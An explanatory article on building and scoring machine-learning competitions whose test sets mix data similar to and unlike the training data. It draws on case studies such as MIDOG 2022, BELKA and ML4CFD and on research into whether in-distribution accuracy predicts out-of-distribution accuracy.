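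Entrants may still get data from a source that the organiser withholds. Many teams start from a network already trained on a large image collection, which may include the withheld contexts. The organisers of a contest based on these photographs banned such networks, as Zhang, He and colleagues (2022) report in *NICO Challenge*. To check compliance, the organisers retrained the top ten teams' models themselves, then tested them on private data. Dissimilar data also becomes less useful when a contest is repeated. *NeurIPS 2024 ML4CFD Competition* (2025), a retrospective on a fluid dynamics contest, recommends adding new hidden data after a contest or in later seasons, because entrants adapt to test cases that organisers have released.

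#### Bengali handwriting

Organisers can also withhold some classes from the training data. *A Large Multi-Target Dataset of Common Bengali Handwritten Graphemes* (Alam, Reasat and colleagues, 2020) describes a Kaggle contest with 2,059 teams. A grapheme is a written unit that combines a root character with optional marks for vowels and consonants. The training data contained common graphemes, and about 900 uncommon ones appeared only in the test data. The organisers put 88.4% of the uncommon graphemes in the private test set. Each writer contributed to only one of the training, public test and private test sets.

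The final top ten had public scores between 0.984 and 0.996 and private scores between 0.954 and 0.976. The first- and third-place teams both scored 0.995 on the public test set but were 0.011 apart on the private one. The winner had prepared for unseen graphemes with a second system, used when its main network had low confidence in an image. This system converted the handwriting into a printed style and covered every possible combination of the known roots and marks.

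The unseen graphemes probably don't explain the whole drop from public to private scores, because Alam and colleagues found that the error rate on them was only 1.31% higher on average. Tuning to the public test set also contributed. Many teams just below the best group had earlier been near the top on the private data, but fell behind after tuning their entries to the public scores. The contest was a good test of how entries handled new writers and new combinations of familiar parts, but it couldn't show whether they would work with another scanner, because the organisers scanned every form on the same device.

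#### MIDOG 2022

The MIDOG 2022 challenge asked entrants to find dividing cells in tumour images, which helps pathologists judge how aggressive a tumour is. Aubreville, Stathonikos and colleagues (2023), in *Domain generalization across tumor types, laboratories, and species*, define a domain as a combination of tumour type, species, laboratory and scanner. The training data had 405 cases from six domains, one of them unlabelled. The final test had 100 cases from ten other domains.

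Entrants could also use a preliminary test once a day, with 20 cases from four further domains. The organisers told them that none of these domains would appear in the final test, so tuning entries to those domains had little point. Each team then had one submission for the final test.

Nine teams reached that stage. The best had an F1 score of 0.764, where F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when an entry misses dividing cells and when it marks the wrong ones. The analysis found small but statistically significant drops on three conditions that were new in the test:

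- Scores were 0.063 lower on cats than on dogs.
- They were 0.052 lower on tumours with spindle-shaped cells than on those whose cells grow in clusters.
- They were 0.047 lower on images from a new scanner than on those from the scanner used for comparison.

These figures don't isolate the effect of each change. All the images from the new scanner also came from a new laboratory and showed tumours of the brain or its lining. One of the two cat tumours also had spindle-shaped cells. When a pathologist relabelled the test images using a chemical stain, about 29% of the dividing cells found had been missing from the original labels. Cat lymphoma made up about 9% of the cases but 21% of those missing cells. Relabelling hardly changed the teams' ranking, but an organiser should check whether labels are less reliable on dissimilar data before attributing a drop in scores to the entries.

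No domain in MIDOG 2022's final test set completely matched a training domain, so it was not quite a mixed test set. The closest was a type of skin tumour in dogs that also appeared in the training data, but the test images came from a different scanner. The organisers could therefore compare unfamiliar domains with one another but couldn't measure the full drop in performance from familiar data.

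### Changing one factor at a time

A low score is easier to explain if each dissimilar example differs from the training data in only one respect. In *OOD-CV*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021) built such a test for ten kinds of object, including cars, boats and chairs. They searched the internet for phrases such as "car+hotdog" to find unusual objects, then removed by hand any images that were unusual in more than one way. They sorted the rest by whether the shape, texture, surroundings or weather was new. They also divided existing images by shape or by pose (the camera's angle to the object) so that the training and test data did not overlap in that respect. Three people removed training images that looked too much like the test images.

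A standard network, ResNet-50, was right on 85.2% of the similar images. Its accuracy was 78.7% with new surroundings, 76.2% with new textures, 73.8% with new poses, 73.2% with new shapes and 69.2% in new weather. Separate scores also show where a method helps and where it doesn't, which a single overall score would hide. A training technique called AugMix, which distorts and blends the training images, raised accuracy in new weather by 6 points but slightly lowered it for new shapes and poses.

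The effects of single changes don't predict the effect of several at once. ResNet-50 lost 11.4 points when only the poses were new and 6.5 when only the surroundings were new, a total of 17.9, but it lost 24.5 when both were new. An entry could therefore pass every test that changes one factor and still struggle in practice, where several often change together.

Real photographs that differ in only one way are also hard to find. *CNS-Bench* (2025) used an image generator to gradually add weather to pictures and compared the results with the weather images in OOD-CV. A ResNet-50 did better on the generated pictures, and the paper infers that the real ones contain other strong changes. The generated weather might also be easier to see through.

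The ECCV 2022 OOD workshop (2022) set unusual rules for a contest on this benchmark. Entrants could use only the supplied training data, and the organisers ranked them on dissimilar data alone. An image classifier was eligible only if its accuracy on similar data was below 91.1%, a limit based on repeated runs of a baseline model. The limit stopped teams from winning just by making a more accurate model overall, but it also excluded any entry that was exceptionally good on both kinds of data.

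### Breaking a known correlation

An organiser who suspects a particular shortcut can build the test around it, as EffiSciences did with the printed words in human_age. This is the most direct way to expose that shortcut, but it leaves others untested. It can also fail badly if the test reverses the correlation instead of removing it.

VQA-CP, a dataset for answering questions about images, was designed to penalise models that guess from the wording of a question without looking at the image. Its questions are grouped by their first few words and their answer, and each whole group goes into either the training or the test data. If questions with a certain opening mostly have the answer "yes" in the training data, they tend to have the answer "no" in the test data.

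Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) show in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* how easily a method can exploit this. They wrote a program that ignores the image, looks up how common each answer was in training for that type of question, and gives rarer answers a higher probability. It answered 83% of the yes/no questions in the test correctly, while the best published method they listed reached about 73%. On similar data, it got only 55% of the yes/no questions right. It also failed almost completely on questions with a wide range of possible answers.

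Teney and colleagues found that most published methods relied on knowledge of how the dataset was built, and that many researchers had used the test set to choose their settings. Researchers usually checked performance on similar data only after retraining the model on another dataset with more balanced answers, which hid how much accuracy the method lost on similar data. Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same trained model on 8,000 examples held back from the original training data. For future datasets, they suggest including several kinds and strengths of change between training and test data, so that no single trick works on all of them.

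An organiser can also ask independent teams to write new data, as in a later challenge on detecting lies told by language models. This can expose quirks of the original data that its creators never noticed, but the organiser has less control over what changes, and the new teams may apply the labels differently.

### Measuring how dissimilar the data are

Whatever the design, an organiser can check whether the dissimilar data really differ from the training data. A common method is to label examples from both with their source and train a classifier to predict it. The classifier's AUROC is the chance that it scores a random example from one source higher than a random example from the other. A value near 0.5 means the classifier can't tell the sources apart, and a value near 1 means it almost always can.

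This number doesn't measure how much harder the task becomes. Suppose a new hospital stamps its name in the corner of every scan. A classifier could identify the source of each scan perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, yet an entry that ignores the corner would score no worse. In human_age, by contrast, half of the test images look like training images. If the faces and words are otherwise alike, even a perfect classifier could reach an AUROC of only 0.75 when separating training images from the whole test set. Yet the accuracy of an entry that relies on the word would fall from 100% to 50%.

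Sharafutdinov, Bhat and colleagues (2022), in *Application of convex hull analysis for the evaluation of data heterogeneity*, found a similar mismatch in real data. Their classifiers could tell apart intensive-care records from any two of four sources, three German hospitals and the American database MIMIC, with an AUROC of at least 0.94. When they trained models to recognise a severe lung condition, the models trained on German data all did worse on the American patients, in one case by 0.26 AUROC, but the model trained on American data did about as well on the German patients as on its own. The AUROC for telling two sources apart is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why performance fell in only one direction.

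Their other measure is directional. They drew the smallest convex shape around one hospital's data, using two measurements at a time, and calculated what share of another hospital's patients fell inside. The American data covered almost all of the German patients, but the German data covered a smaller share of the American patients. This fits the pattern of losses, but there were only four datasets, and the German and American sources also used different diagnostic codes for the condition.

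In *NICO++*, Zhang and colleagues try to measure changes in the inputs (covariate shift) separately from changes in the labelling rule (concept shift). For concept shift, they train one model on each domain and measure how often the two disagree on the same images. Their own dataset has a concept shift of 0.15 to 0.19 by this measure, compared with 0.43 to 0.54 for PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. But the models can also disagree because one fails to generalise, even if the labelling rule hasn't changed. For example, a model trained on photographs may not recognise a dog in a sketch that a model trained on sketches labels correctly, even though people would call the animal a dog in both kinds of picture.

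### Changes that nobody could have prepared for

Entrants may object that a test with dissimilar data judges them on changes they had no way to anticipate. They are right if the labelling rule changes, as in the earlier example of cats relabelled "dog". Zhang and colleagues prove, under mild conditions on how errors are counted, that every entry satisfies

test error ≥ concept shift − covariate shift − training error

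If the labelling rule changes a lot and the inputs change little, any entry that fits the training data well must do badly on the test, so ranking entries on such data would reward luck or a failure to learn.

The objection is weaker if the rule stays the same, but the training data may still give entrants too little information. Organisers can provide clues without revealing the test. They can include several domains in the training data, so entrants can see which features stay useful when conditions change. They can also supply unlabelled examples, as the MIDOG organisers did with 51 cases of human melanoma, a tumour that also appeared in the final test. In the nested design, the public test set shows entrants that conditions will go beyond those in the training data.

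A change that is unfair to entrants can still be informative for the organiser. If every entry fails on images from a new scanner, a hospital with that scanner should know about it, whether or not anyone could have prepared. The organiser can report those results without counting them towards the prize.

Organisers can also check whether the dissimilar part is solvable by training a model on separate examples from the withheld domains. Zhang and colleagues did this for the four withheld contexts described earlier. A network trained on examples from those contexts scored between 84% and 87% on all four, compared with 73% to 81% for the network trained without them. The contexts were about equally hard for the network trained on them, so most of the variation in the other network's scores came from unfamiliarity. A low score from the network trained on those contexts would have suggested bad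 labels or images that are hard for any model. A high score shows that the withheld contexts are learnable, but not that entrants could have learned enough about them from the training data they were given.

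## How a mixed test set is scored

The organiser of a mixed test set has to combine each entry's results on similar and dissimilar data into one ranking. Different rules for combining them can produce different winners from the same results, even if the scores contain no noise.

### The pooled score

Let A be an entry's accuracy on the similar data and B its accuracy on the dissimilar data. The pooled score is their weighted average,

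S = (1 − w)A + wB

where w is the dissimilar share. If the organiser just counts right answers over the whole test set, w equals the fraction of examples that are dissimilar, so it depends on how much of each kind of data the organiser happened to collect. The organiser can instead calculate A and B separately and choose w, although a large weight on a small dissimilar part makes the score noisier.

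Suppose a brittle entry leads by a on the similar data, and a robust entry leads by b on the dissimilar data. The robust entry has the higher pooled score when

wb > (1 − w)a

Solving for w gives the overtaking share, the weight at which the two entries tie:

w* = a / (a + b)

For example, the brittle entry might score 0.95 on similar data and 0.55 on dissimilar data, while the robust entry scores 0.90 and 0.80. Then a is 0.05, b is 0.25, and the entries tie at w = 0.05 / 0.30, or 1/6. With 10% dissimilar data, the brittle entry wins 0.91 to 0.89. With an even mixture, as in human_age, the robust entry wins 0.85 to 0.75.

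The brittle entry may be the right winner at 10%. If one case in ten is unfamiliar in practice and all mistakes are equally serious, it will make fewer mistakes overall. But organisers rarely know how common unfamiliar cases will be. Nearly all patients at a hospital that supplied no training data might count as dissimilar data, in which case w should be close to 1 for that hospital.

### Alternatives to pooling

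The table shows how the same two entries, and a third that guesses between two equally common answers, score under several rules. It assumes that each entry does equally well in all familiar domains, and equally well in all unfamiliar ones.

| Rule | Brittle entry | Robust entry | Guessing entry | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled score, w = 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.50 | Brittle |
| Pooled score, w = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.50 | Robust |
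| Equal weight per domain (four familiar, two unfamiliar) | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.50 | Robust |
| Score in the worst domain | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Robust |
| At least 0.85 on similar data, then highest score on dissimilar data | 0.55 | 0.80 | Excluded | Robust |
| Average rank on the two parts | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | Tie |
| Smallest drop from A to B | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | Guessing |

**Equal weight per domain** keeps a large hospital from dominating the score. The score is still pooled, with w equal to the fraction of domains that are unfamiliar. With five familiar hospitals and one unfamiliar one, the brittle and robust entries tie again. The result therefore depends on how the organiser draws domain boundaries. If two departments of the unfamiliar hospital counted as separate domains, the robust entry would win. Very small domains are also a problem, because a handful of examples gets as much weight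 as thousands. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) addresses this on a collection of wildlife photographs by averaging only over locations with at least 50 examples.

The worst-domain score suits an organiser who needs an entry to work in every domain. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports it alongside an average that weights each group by its size in the training data. A domain absent from the training data would have zero weight in that average, so the average alone would not work for a mixed test set.

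The worst-domain score depends on only one domain, whose score may be low because its labels are bad. It also tends to be too low when domains are small. For example, an entry with a true accuracy of 80% in each of ten domains, tested on 50 examples from each, would have an expected worst-domain score of about 71%. A good worst-domain score also applies only to the conditions in the test. In the same paper, a training method called PDE had slightly better worst-group accuracy than the paper's own method on the original data, but its performance fell by about 35% when the examples within the smallest groups changed.

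**Setting a minimum score on similar data, then ranking on dissimilar data,** excludes entries that never learned the task, but the result depends heavily on the minimum. A minimum of 0.85 admits both the brittle and the robust entry, and the robust one wins, whereas a minimum of 0.92 excludes the robust entry. Above the minimum, scores on similar data don't affect the ranking, so an entry with 0.85 on similar data and 0.81 on dissimilar data would beat the robust entry's 0.90 and 0.80.

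**Averaging ranks** is convenient when scores have different units, but it ignores the size of each lead, so the brittle entry's 5-point lead counts as much as the robust entry's 25-point lead. An entry that cannot win can also change which entry does. If the guessing entry is replaced by one that scores 0.93 on similar data and 0.50 on dissimilar data, the robust entry falls to third on similar data and the brittle entry wins. If the replacement scores 0.85 and 0.70 instead, the robust entry wins. A team could exploit this by submitting such an entry from a second account.

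### Why the drop is a poor ranking rule

The drop from accuracy on similar data (A) to accuracy on dissimilar data (B) is a bad way to rank entries, though it seems like a natural measure of how well they generalise. An entry that guesses on every example has about the same accuracy on both kinds of data, so it shows almost no drop. Ranking by the smallest drop is the same as ranking by B − A, which gives A a negative weight, so a team could raise its rank by deliberately answering similar examples wrong.

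The drop also mixes up an entry's weakness with the difficulty of the new data. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, separate the two with a second comparison. Suppose a language model scores 90 on the domain it was trained on and 75 on each of two new domains. The usual measure, which they call the source drop, is 15 points in both cases. Now suppose the same model would have scored 80 on the first new domain if it had been trained there, and only 70 on the second. The target drop, which uses those scores as the reference, is 5 points for the first domain and −5 for the second. In general,

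source drop = target drop + difference in difficulty

where the difference in difficulty is the score on the original domain minus the score the model would get on the new domain after training there. Here it is 10 points for the first domain and 20 for the second.

Calderon and colleagues measured both drops in more than 14,000 combinations of model, training domain and test domain, across seven language tasks. Large source drops often came from moving to a harder domain. More training data improved performance on both familiar and unfamiliar domains but could slightly increase the drop. Ranking by the drop could therefore place an entry below a worse version of itself trained on fewer examples.

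The target drop helps an organiser interpret a low B, but it doesn't fix the ranking problem, since a guessing entry has no target drop either. The organiser can usually ignore difficulty when ranking entries, because they are all tested on the same dissimilar data.

### When an entry orders examples well but makes bad decisions

So far A and B have been accuracies, but many entries produce a score for each example, such as an estimated risk of disease, and someone has to pick a threshold to turn that score into a decision. Suppose an entry gives healthy patients at familiar hospitals scores between 0.1 and 0.4 and ill patients scores between 0.6 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 separates them perfectly. At a new hospital, a different scanner halves every score, so healthy patients score between 0.05 and 0.2 and ill patients between 0.3 and 0.45. With the threshold still at 0.5, the entry classifies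 everyone as healthy. But every ill patient still scores above every healthy one, so the AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 0.25 would classify every patient correctly.

Whether this entry has generalised depends on how people will use it. AUROC is the more relevant measure if the new hospital can reset the threshold using some of its own labelled cases, but accuracy at the fixed threshold is more relevant if the hospital has to use the software as delivered. The choice of measure can change the conclusion drawn from a whole contest, as in the sepsis challenge discussed later.

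An ordering measure such as AUROC can also mislead if the organiser calculates it over all domains at once. Suppose two hospitals have equally many patients, and 80% are ill at the first and 20% at the second. An entry that takes the shortcut of recognising only the hospital gives every patient at the first a score of 0.9 and every patient at the second 0.1. Its AUROC within each hospital is 0.5, no better than guessing. When the hospitals are pooled, the probability that a random ill patient comes from the first and a random healthy patient from the second is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The probability that both come from the same hospital is 0.32, and because their scores tie, these pairs count half and add 0.16. The pooled AUROC is therefore 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.

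In BELKA, a 2024 Kaggle contest, entrants predicted which small molecules bind to each of three proteins. The test data included molecules that shared chemical building blocks with the training data, molecules with new building blocks, and molecules from a new library. The organisers' slides, NeurIPS's *BELKA* (2024), explain that they rejected accuracy because the data were so imbalanced that an entry could have scored well by predicting that nothing binds. They chose average precision, which rewards an entry for ranking the binding molecules near the top of its list. At first they calculated it over all groups together, which they later called a mistake. They changed the metric to score each combination of data type and protein separately and then average the scores.

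### The ML4CFD competition

The 2024 ML4CFD contest combined performance on similar data, performance on dissimilar data and several other criteria into one score. Entrants had to approximate slow computer simulations of air flowing around airfoils, the cross-sections of wings. The training data were 103 simulations with Reynolds numbers between 3 and 5 million. The Reynolds number combines the flow's speed, the wing's size and the air's viscosity. The test had 200 simulations from the same range and 496 from outside it, with Reynolds numbers of 2 to 3 million or 5 to 6 million.

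The organisers published the formula, along with scores from a preliminary edition of the contest, in *NeurIPS 2024 ML4CFD Competition*, their design paper of July 2024:

global score = 0.4 × general performance + 0.3 × physics + 0.3 × dissimilar data

The general performance part covered the predicted speed, pressure and turbulence of the air on similar data, with a quarter of its weight on how fast the entry ran. The physics part covered lift and drag, also on similar data. The dissimilar part repeated all of these measurements outside the training range, again with a quarter of its weight on how fast the entry ran.

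Accuracy on dissimilar data therefore made up 22.5% of the global score, accuracy on similar data 60%, and running speed 17.5%. Dissimilar data carried about 27% of the weight given to accuracy. If the organisers had pooled the simulations, it would have carried 71%, because 496 of the 696 simulations were dissimilar.

For each predicted quantity, an entry received zero, one or two points depending on which of two thresholds it met. The leading six of the ten entries on the final leaderboard in the retrospective, *NeurIPS 2024 ML4CFD Competition*, scored as follows:

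| Entry | Global score (out of 100) | General performance | Physics | Dissimilar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safran-Tech | 84.68 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| aK | 80.54 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| adama | 77.45 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| aeroairbus | 71.21 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| jacobhelwig | 50.61 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| optuq | 49.25 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

Safran-Tech's entry was first or joint first on every part, so it would have won under any positive weights. It reshaped every airfoil into a common form and then applied Gaussian process regression, a standard statistical method, rather than deep learning. The deep learning entries ran two to three times faster, but speed didn't add enough to their scores to make up the difference.

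The weights did affect the lower places. For adama to overtake aK, the dissimilar part would have needed a weight of about 0.6. It contained 0.71 of the simulations, so adama would have come second if the organisers had weighted the parts by number of simulations. Jacobhelwig and optuq would have changed places at a weight of about one half.

A total score like this is hard to interpret without its parts. OpenFOAM, the simulator whose results were used as the correct answers, scored 82.5 because it got no points for speed, so the winner beat it without being more accurate.

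The contest organisers' baseline, a simple neural network, preserved the ordering of lifts better than their values. Its average relative error in lift was 0.37 on similar data and 0.71 on dissimilar data, but the rank correlation between its predicted lifts and the true ones fell only from 0.96 to 0.92. An engineer could still have used it to pick out the airfoils with the most lift, though not to calculate how much weight they would carry. It was no use for ranking airfoils by drag or for calculating their drag, with a rank correlation of about zero on both kinds of data.

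### Trying the rule on invented submissions

An organiser can find many flaws in a scoring rule before the contest by making up submissions and seeing where they rank. Anderson-Cook and colleagues did this for the urban radiation search. On each run with a radioactive source, a submission earned credit for detecting the source, identifying it and locating it. The researchers first asked experts how to weight the three. Then they made submissions with deliberate faults. One was right about everything except the runs with highly enriched uranium, and another was off by one second in locating every source. They scored these submissions and adjusted the weights until the ranking matched the experts' priorities. Runs without a source ended up with half the weight of the others, because the task was simpler on those runs.

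For a mixed test set, the invented submissions should include at least one that guesses, one that follows a known shortcut perfectly, and a pair like the brittle and robust entries above. The organiser should write down the desired order before calculating any scores. In ML4CFD, it would have been useful to add a program that instantly returned worthless predictions. With full marks for speed and none for anything else, it would have scored 17.5 out of 100, almost the same as the tenth-placed entry's 17.57. It would still have scored well below the nine entries that passed the organisers' acceptance threshold.

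Such a trial would probably have helped the 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge, in which teams predicted how suppressing one gene changes gene activity in human cells. According to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, the score combined three measures, one of which was the average error across all genes. Almost every entry did worse on that measure than a naive prediction of the average cell, but the scoring rule didn't penalise them. The measure stopped influencing the leaderboard, and the top teams concentrated on the other two. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2*, a newsletter by gmdbioinformatics, argued that even nearly random predictions could then get excellent scores.

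One of the other measures was also flawed, because its scores rose when teams made their predicted changes larger. *How did we get a regression model to the top*, an account by Turbine, a company that took part, describes teams rescaling their predictions for this reason, which did not necessarily make them more biologically correct. A random submission would have directly tested the missing penalty, and a plausible submission with every predicted change multiplied by ten would have tested the effect of size.

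Arc Institute thought it unfair to change the scoring drastically mid-contest, so it added a second $100,000 prize instead. It took the 50 final entries with the highest main scores, ranked them on seven measures and averaged the ranks. The winner, Altos Labs, had not been among the top three on the main score. For the next contest, Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) announced a ranking based on six measures, because a narrow score encourages teams to optimise the metric instead of the biology.

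Invented submissions only reveal the faults that the organiser thinks of. A team with months to study the rule may find others.

### One number for the prize, two for the results

A contest with a prize needs a single winner. Anderson-Cook and colleagues accept that a live leaderboard has to reduce performance to one number, because it must rank every submission as it arrives. Entrants also need to know what to improve. Without a formula for combining A and B that is fixed in advance, both the brittle and the robust team could claim to have won, and the organiser could choose whichever it preferred afterwards.

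Organisers can still publish the separate scores, A and B, once the contest is over, so that readers can weight them to suit their own use. In the earlier example, a reader who expects 5% of cases to be unfamiliar would choose the brittle entry, and one who expects 30% would choose the robust one.

A breakdown can also show that the runner-up is better for some purposes. In the radiation contest, the winning team correctly identified weapons-grade plutonium in 1,068 of 1,847 runs and the second team in 967. The second team identified it in 37 runs that the winner got wrong, so combining the two methods might have beaten either. The second team was also better at recognising streets with no source, except at high speeds, where the two were about equal. A city worried mainly about false alarms might reasonably have preferred the second team's entry.

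BELKA is an even better argument for separate scores. Its organisers wanted to find out whether machine learning could predict binding in new areas of chemistry. The winner, first of 1,950 teams according to NeurIPS's *Predict New Medicines with BELKA* (2024), had checked the model on 9 million molecules chosen to have non-shared building blocks. But when the organisers separated the results by type of molecule, they found that contestants did well on familiar building blocks, less well on new ones, and didn't generalise at all to new libraries. The overall ranking couldn't show that nobody had solved the part of the problem the organisers cared about most.

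## Experiments on whether success on similar data predicts success on dissimilar data

Scoring similar and dissimilar data separately can change the choice of winner only if the two kinds of data rank entries differently. If accuracy on dissimilar data always rose with accuracy on similar data, by the same formula for every entry, both scores would rank entries in the same order. So would a pooled score, whatever the share of dissimilar data. An organiser would still need dissimilar data to measure how much accuracy entries lose on them, but not to rank the entries.

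Researchers can test whether success on similar data predicts success on dissimilar data by training many models on the same data, then ranking them by their scores on each kind of test data. In 2021 the two rankings seemed to agree in most cases. Later experiments found more exceptions, including some in which the rankings reverse.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours and logistic regression to large neural networks. They converted each model's accuracies on similar and dissimilar data with the probit transform, then plotted one against the other. The transform gives the point on a standard bell curve where the share of the area to the left equals the accuracy, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. On this scale the models fell close to a straight line for most of the datasets.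 In the table, R² is the share of the variation in dissimilar scores that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Dissimilar data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | A re-collected test set, CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | The same classes from another source, CINIC-10 | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Test photographs with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
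| ImageNet photographs | A re-collected test set, ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Rendered household objects | New lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife photographs | Cameras in new places, networks pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs | Cameras in new places, networks trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

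Models usually lost accuracy on the new data, but the loss could be predicted from their accuracy on data similar to the training set. In tests on CIFAR-10, changing a model's settings, stopping its training early or giving it as little as 1% of the training data affected its accuracy on both kinds of data but not the relationship between the two.

Miller and colleagues also proved that such a line appears in a simple setting. There are two classes, and the examples of each form a round cloud of points in a space with d dimensions. The clouds have their centres at μ and −μ, and each has spread σ. A linear classifier judges a point by its position along one direction, θ, which has length 1. Its accuracy is A = Φ(θ·μ / σ), where Φ reverses the probit transform. In the new data, the centre μ moves to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the spread becomes γσ. Substituting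 these into the formula gives

Φ⁻¹(B) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(A) + (β/(γσ)) × θ·Δ

The first term is the same straight line for every classifier. The second is usually tiny, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost at right angles to any fixed one. With a slope α/γ of 0.7, an entry that scores 95% on similar data scores about 87.5% on dissimilar data, and one that scores 90% scores about 81.5%, so their order stays the same.

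The proof assumes that the change is unrelated to what the models have learned. If a shortcut reverses, Δ points against a feature that some entries use heavily and others ignore, so the second term can be large and vary between entries.

Even a nearly perfect line can leave the winner open. R² is high partly because the plots include models of very different quality, while the leaders of a challenge tend to have similar scores. Suppose R² is 0.984 over all models, and the leaders' scores on similar data are spread only a tenth as widely. If the scatter around the line stays the same, R² among the leaders is

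0.01 × 0.984 / (0.01 × 0.984 + 0.016) ≈ 0.38

Some of that scatter is sampling noise, but the rest consists of real differences that similar data can't reveal.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. When they added ordinary random noise to the CIFAR-10 test photographs, R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical pattern (covariance) as the photographs, as their theory predicts. The exception most relevant to challenges came from Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which models look for tumours. Models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a new one. Averaging each type of model over ten training runs did not remove the spread.

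### When the two rankings reverse

It's easy to build a case where the model that does better on similar data does worse on dissimilar data. In one experiment from *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), shape determined the right label, but colour also matched the label with probability p in training and 1 − p in the dissimilar test. At p = 0.98, an ordinary model's training accuracy approached 99%, but its accuracy on dissimilar data fell to 14%. A model that used only shape stayed near 85% on both. If the ordinary model also got 99% on fresh similar data, the shape model would trail by 14 points there and lead by 71 points on dissimilar data, so it would have the higher pooled score once dissimilar data made up more than 14 / (14 + 71), or about 16%, of the test set.

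Reversals also occur in data not designed to produce them. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, used Camelyon17 again. They took ten networks that differed in their pretraining and retrained only the last layer of each, for between one and ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, longer training tended to raise accuracy slightly at familiar hospitals and lower it at the new one. The pattern became much clearer when they trained sets of 24 last layers together and penalised them for relying on the same features. Accuracy first rose on both similar and dissimilar data, then fell on the dissimilar data while it kept rising on the similar data.

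Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this inverse relation because of the models they chose. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the ordinary models trained for ten passes, for all ten networks together, the downward slopes disappeared and the points formed a vertical line. They also found inverse relations, to varying degrees, on four of five further datasets without using the special training method.

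Their paper distinguishes five patterns, and each has a different consequence for a mixed test set:

| Pattern across models | Likely cause | Effect of dissimilar data on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Both accuracies rise together | Mild change in the data | Little, except between close entries |
| Similar accuracy is equal, dissimilar accuracy varies | Several rules fit the training data equally well | Can decide the winner |
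| Every model does badly on dissimilar data | Change too severe for anything to carry over | Mostly noise |
| No clear trend | Several rules fit, and some models also learn the task poorly | Can change places throughout |
| One accuracy rises as the other falls | Training rewards a feature that misleads on the new data | Can reverse the order |

The last pattern can affect which version of a model a team submits. Teams often save several versions during training and submit the one that does best on held-back similar data. In two of the datasets, one of research papers from different years and one of birds on land or water backgrounds, this would often have meant discarding the version that did best on dissimilar data. The discarded version would never be scored on the mixed test set, which is another reason to tell entrants that the test contains dissimilar data.

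*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that bad training labels combined with many irrelevant features can be enough to produce the same reversal, making the relation negative. To fit a mislabelled example, a model has to use something other than the features that determine the right answer. This may reduce accuracy only a little on similar data but a lot when the irrelevant features change. The proof covers linear classifiers.

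*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) gave two models that handle both images and text extra training on mixtures of ordinary examples and examples that break a shortcut. As the share of shortcut-breaking examples rose from 0 to 100%, both models improved on kinds of shortcut they hadn't trained on and got worse on ordinary examples.

### Whether a test that shows the line can detect shortcuts

If shortcuts are common, it's odd that so many datasets show accuracy on the line. Research on training methods raised a related puzzle. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared ordinary training with methods designed to generalise to new domains, using seven datasets. When they tuned ordinary training carefully, it did as well as the best of the specialised methods. This may mean that the specialised methods don't work, or that the datasets didn't contain the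 problems those methods were designed to fix.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, defend the second interpretation. They derive the conditions under which a change in the data reveals that a model relies on a shortcut, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. A dataset that shows accuracy on the line therefore fails the conditions, and most of the leading datasets they checked show it. Stanford HAI's account of the work, *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), gives the example of a model for recognising collapsed lungs. Many of the X-rays showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. If X-rays from a new hospital also show tubes in patients with collapsed lungs, a model that looks for tubes will do well there too, and the test will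 make it look robust.

The argument is a convincing warning about what a high score means, but a test with a line can still be useful, because the change in the test may be the one that entries will meet in practice. An organiser who wants to recognise animals at new camera sites has good reason to use photographs from new sites, even if the best entries on the old sites also win there. A test without a line isn't necessarily good, since bad labels or an impossible task would also remove the line. Teney and colleagues also found that whether a line appears depends on which models are plotted. If every model relies on the same shortcut to the same degree, a plot can't show how well a model that avoids it would perform.

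A trend line over all the dissimilar data can also hide a reversal on part of it. Suppose one model scores 80% on similar data and a second scores 90%. On half of the dissimilar examples, the second model is more accurate (80% against 60%), and on the other half it is less accurate (50% against 60%). Its overall accuracy on dissimilar data is 65% against 60%, so the better model on similar data also looks better on dissimilar data.

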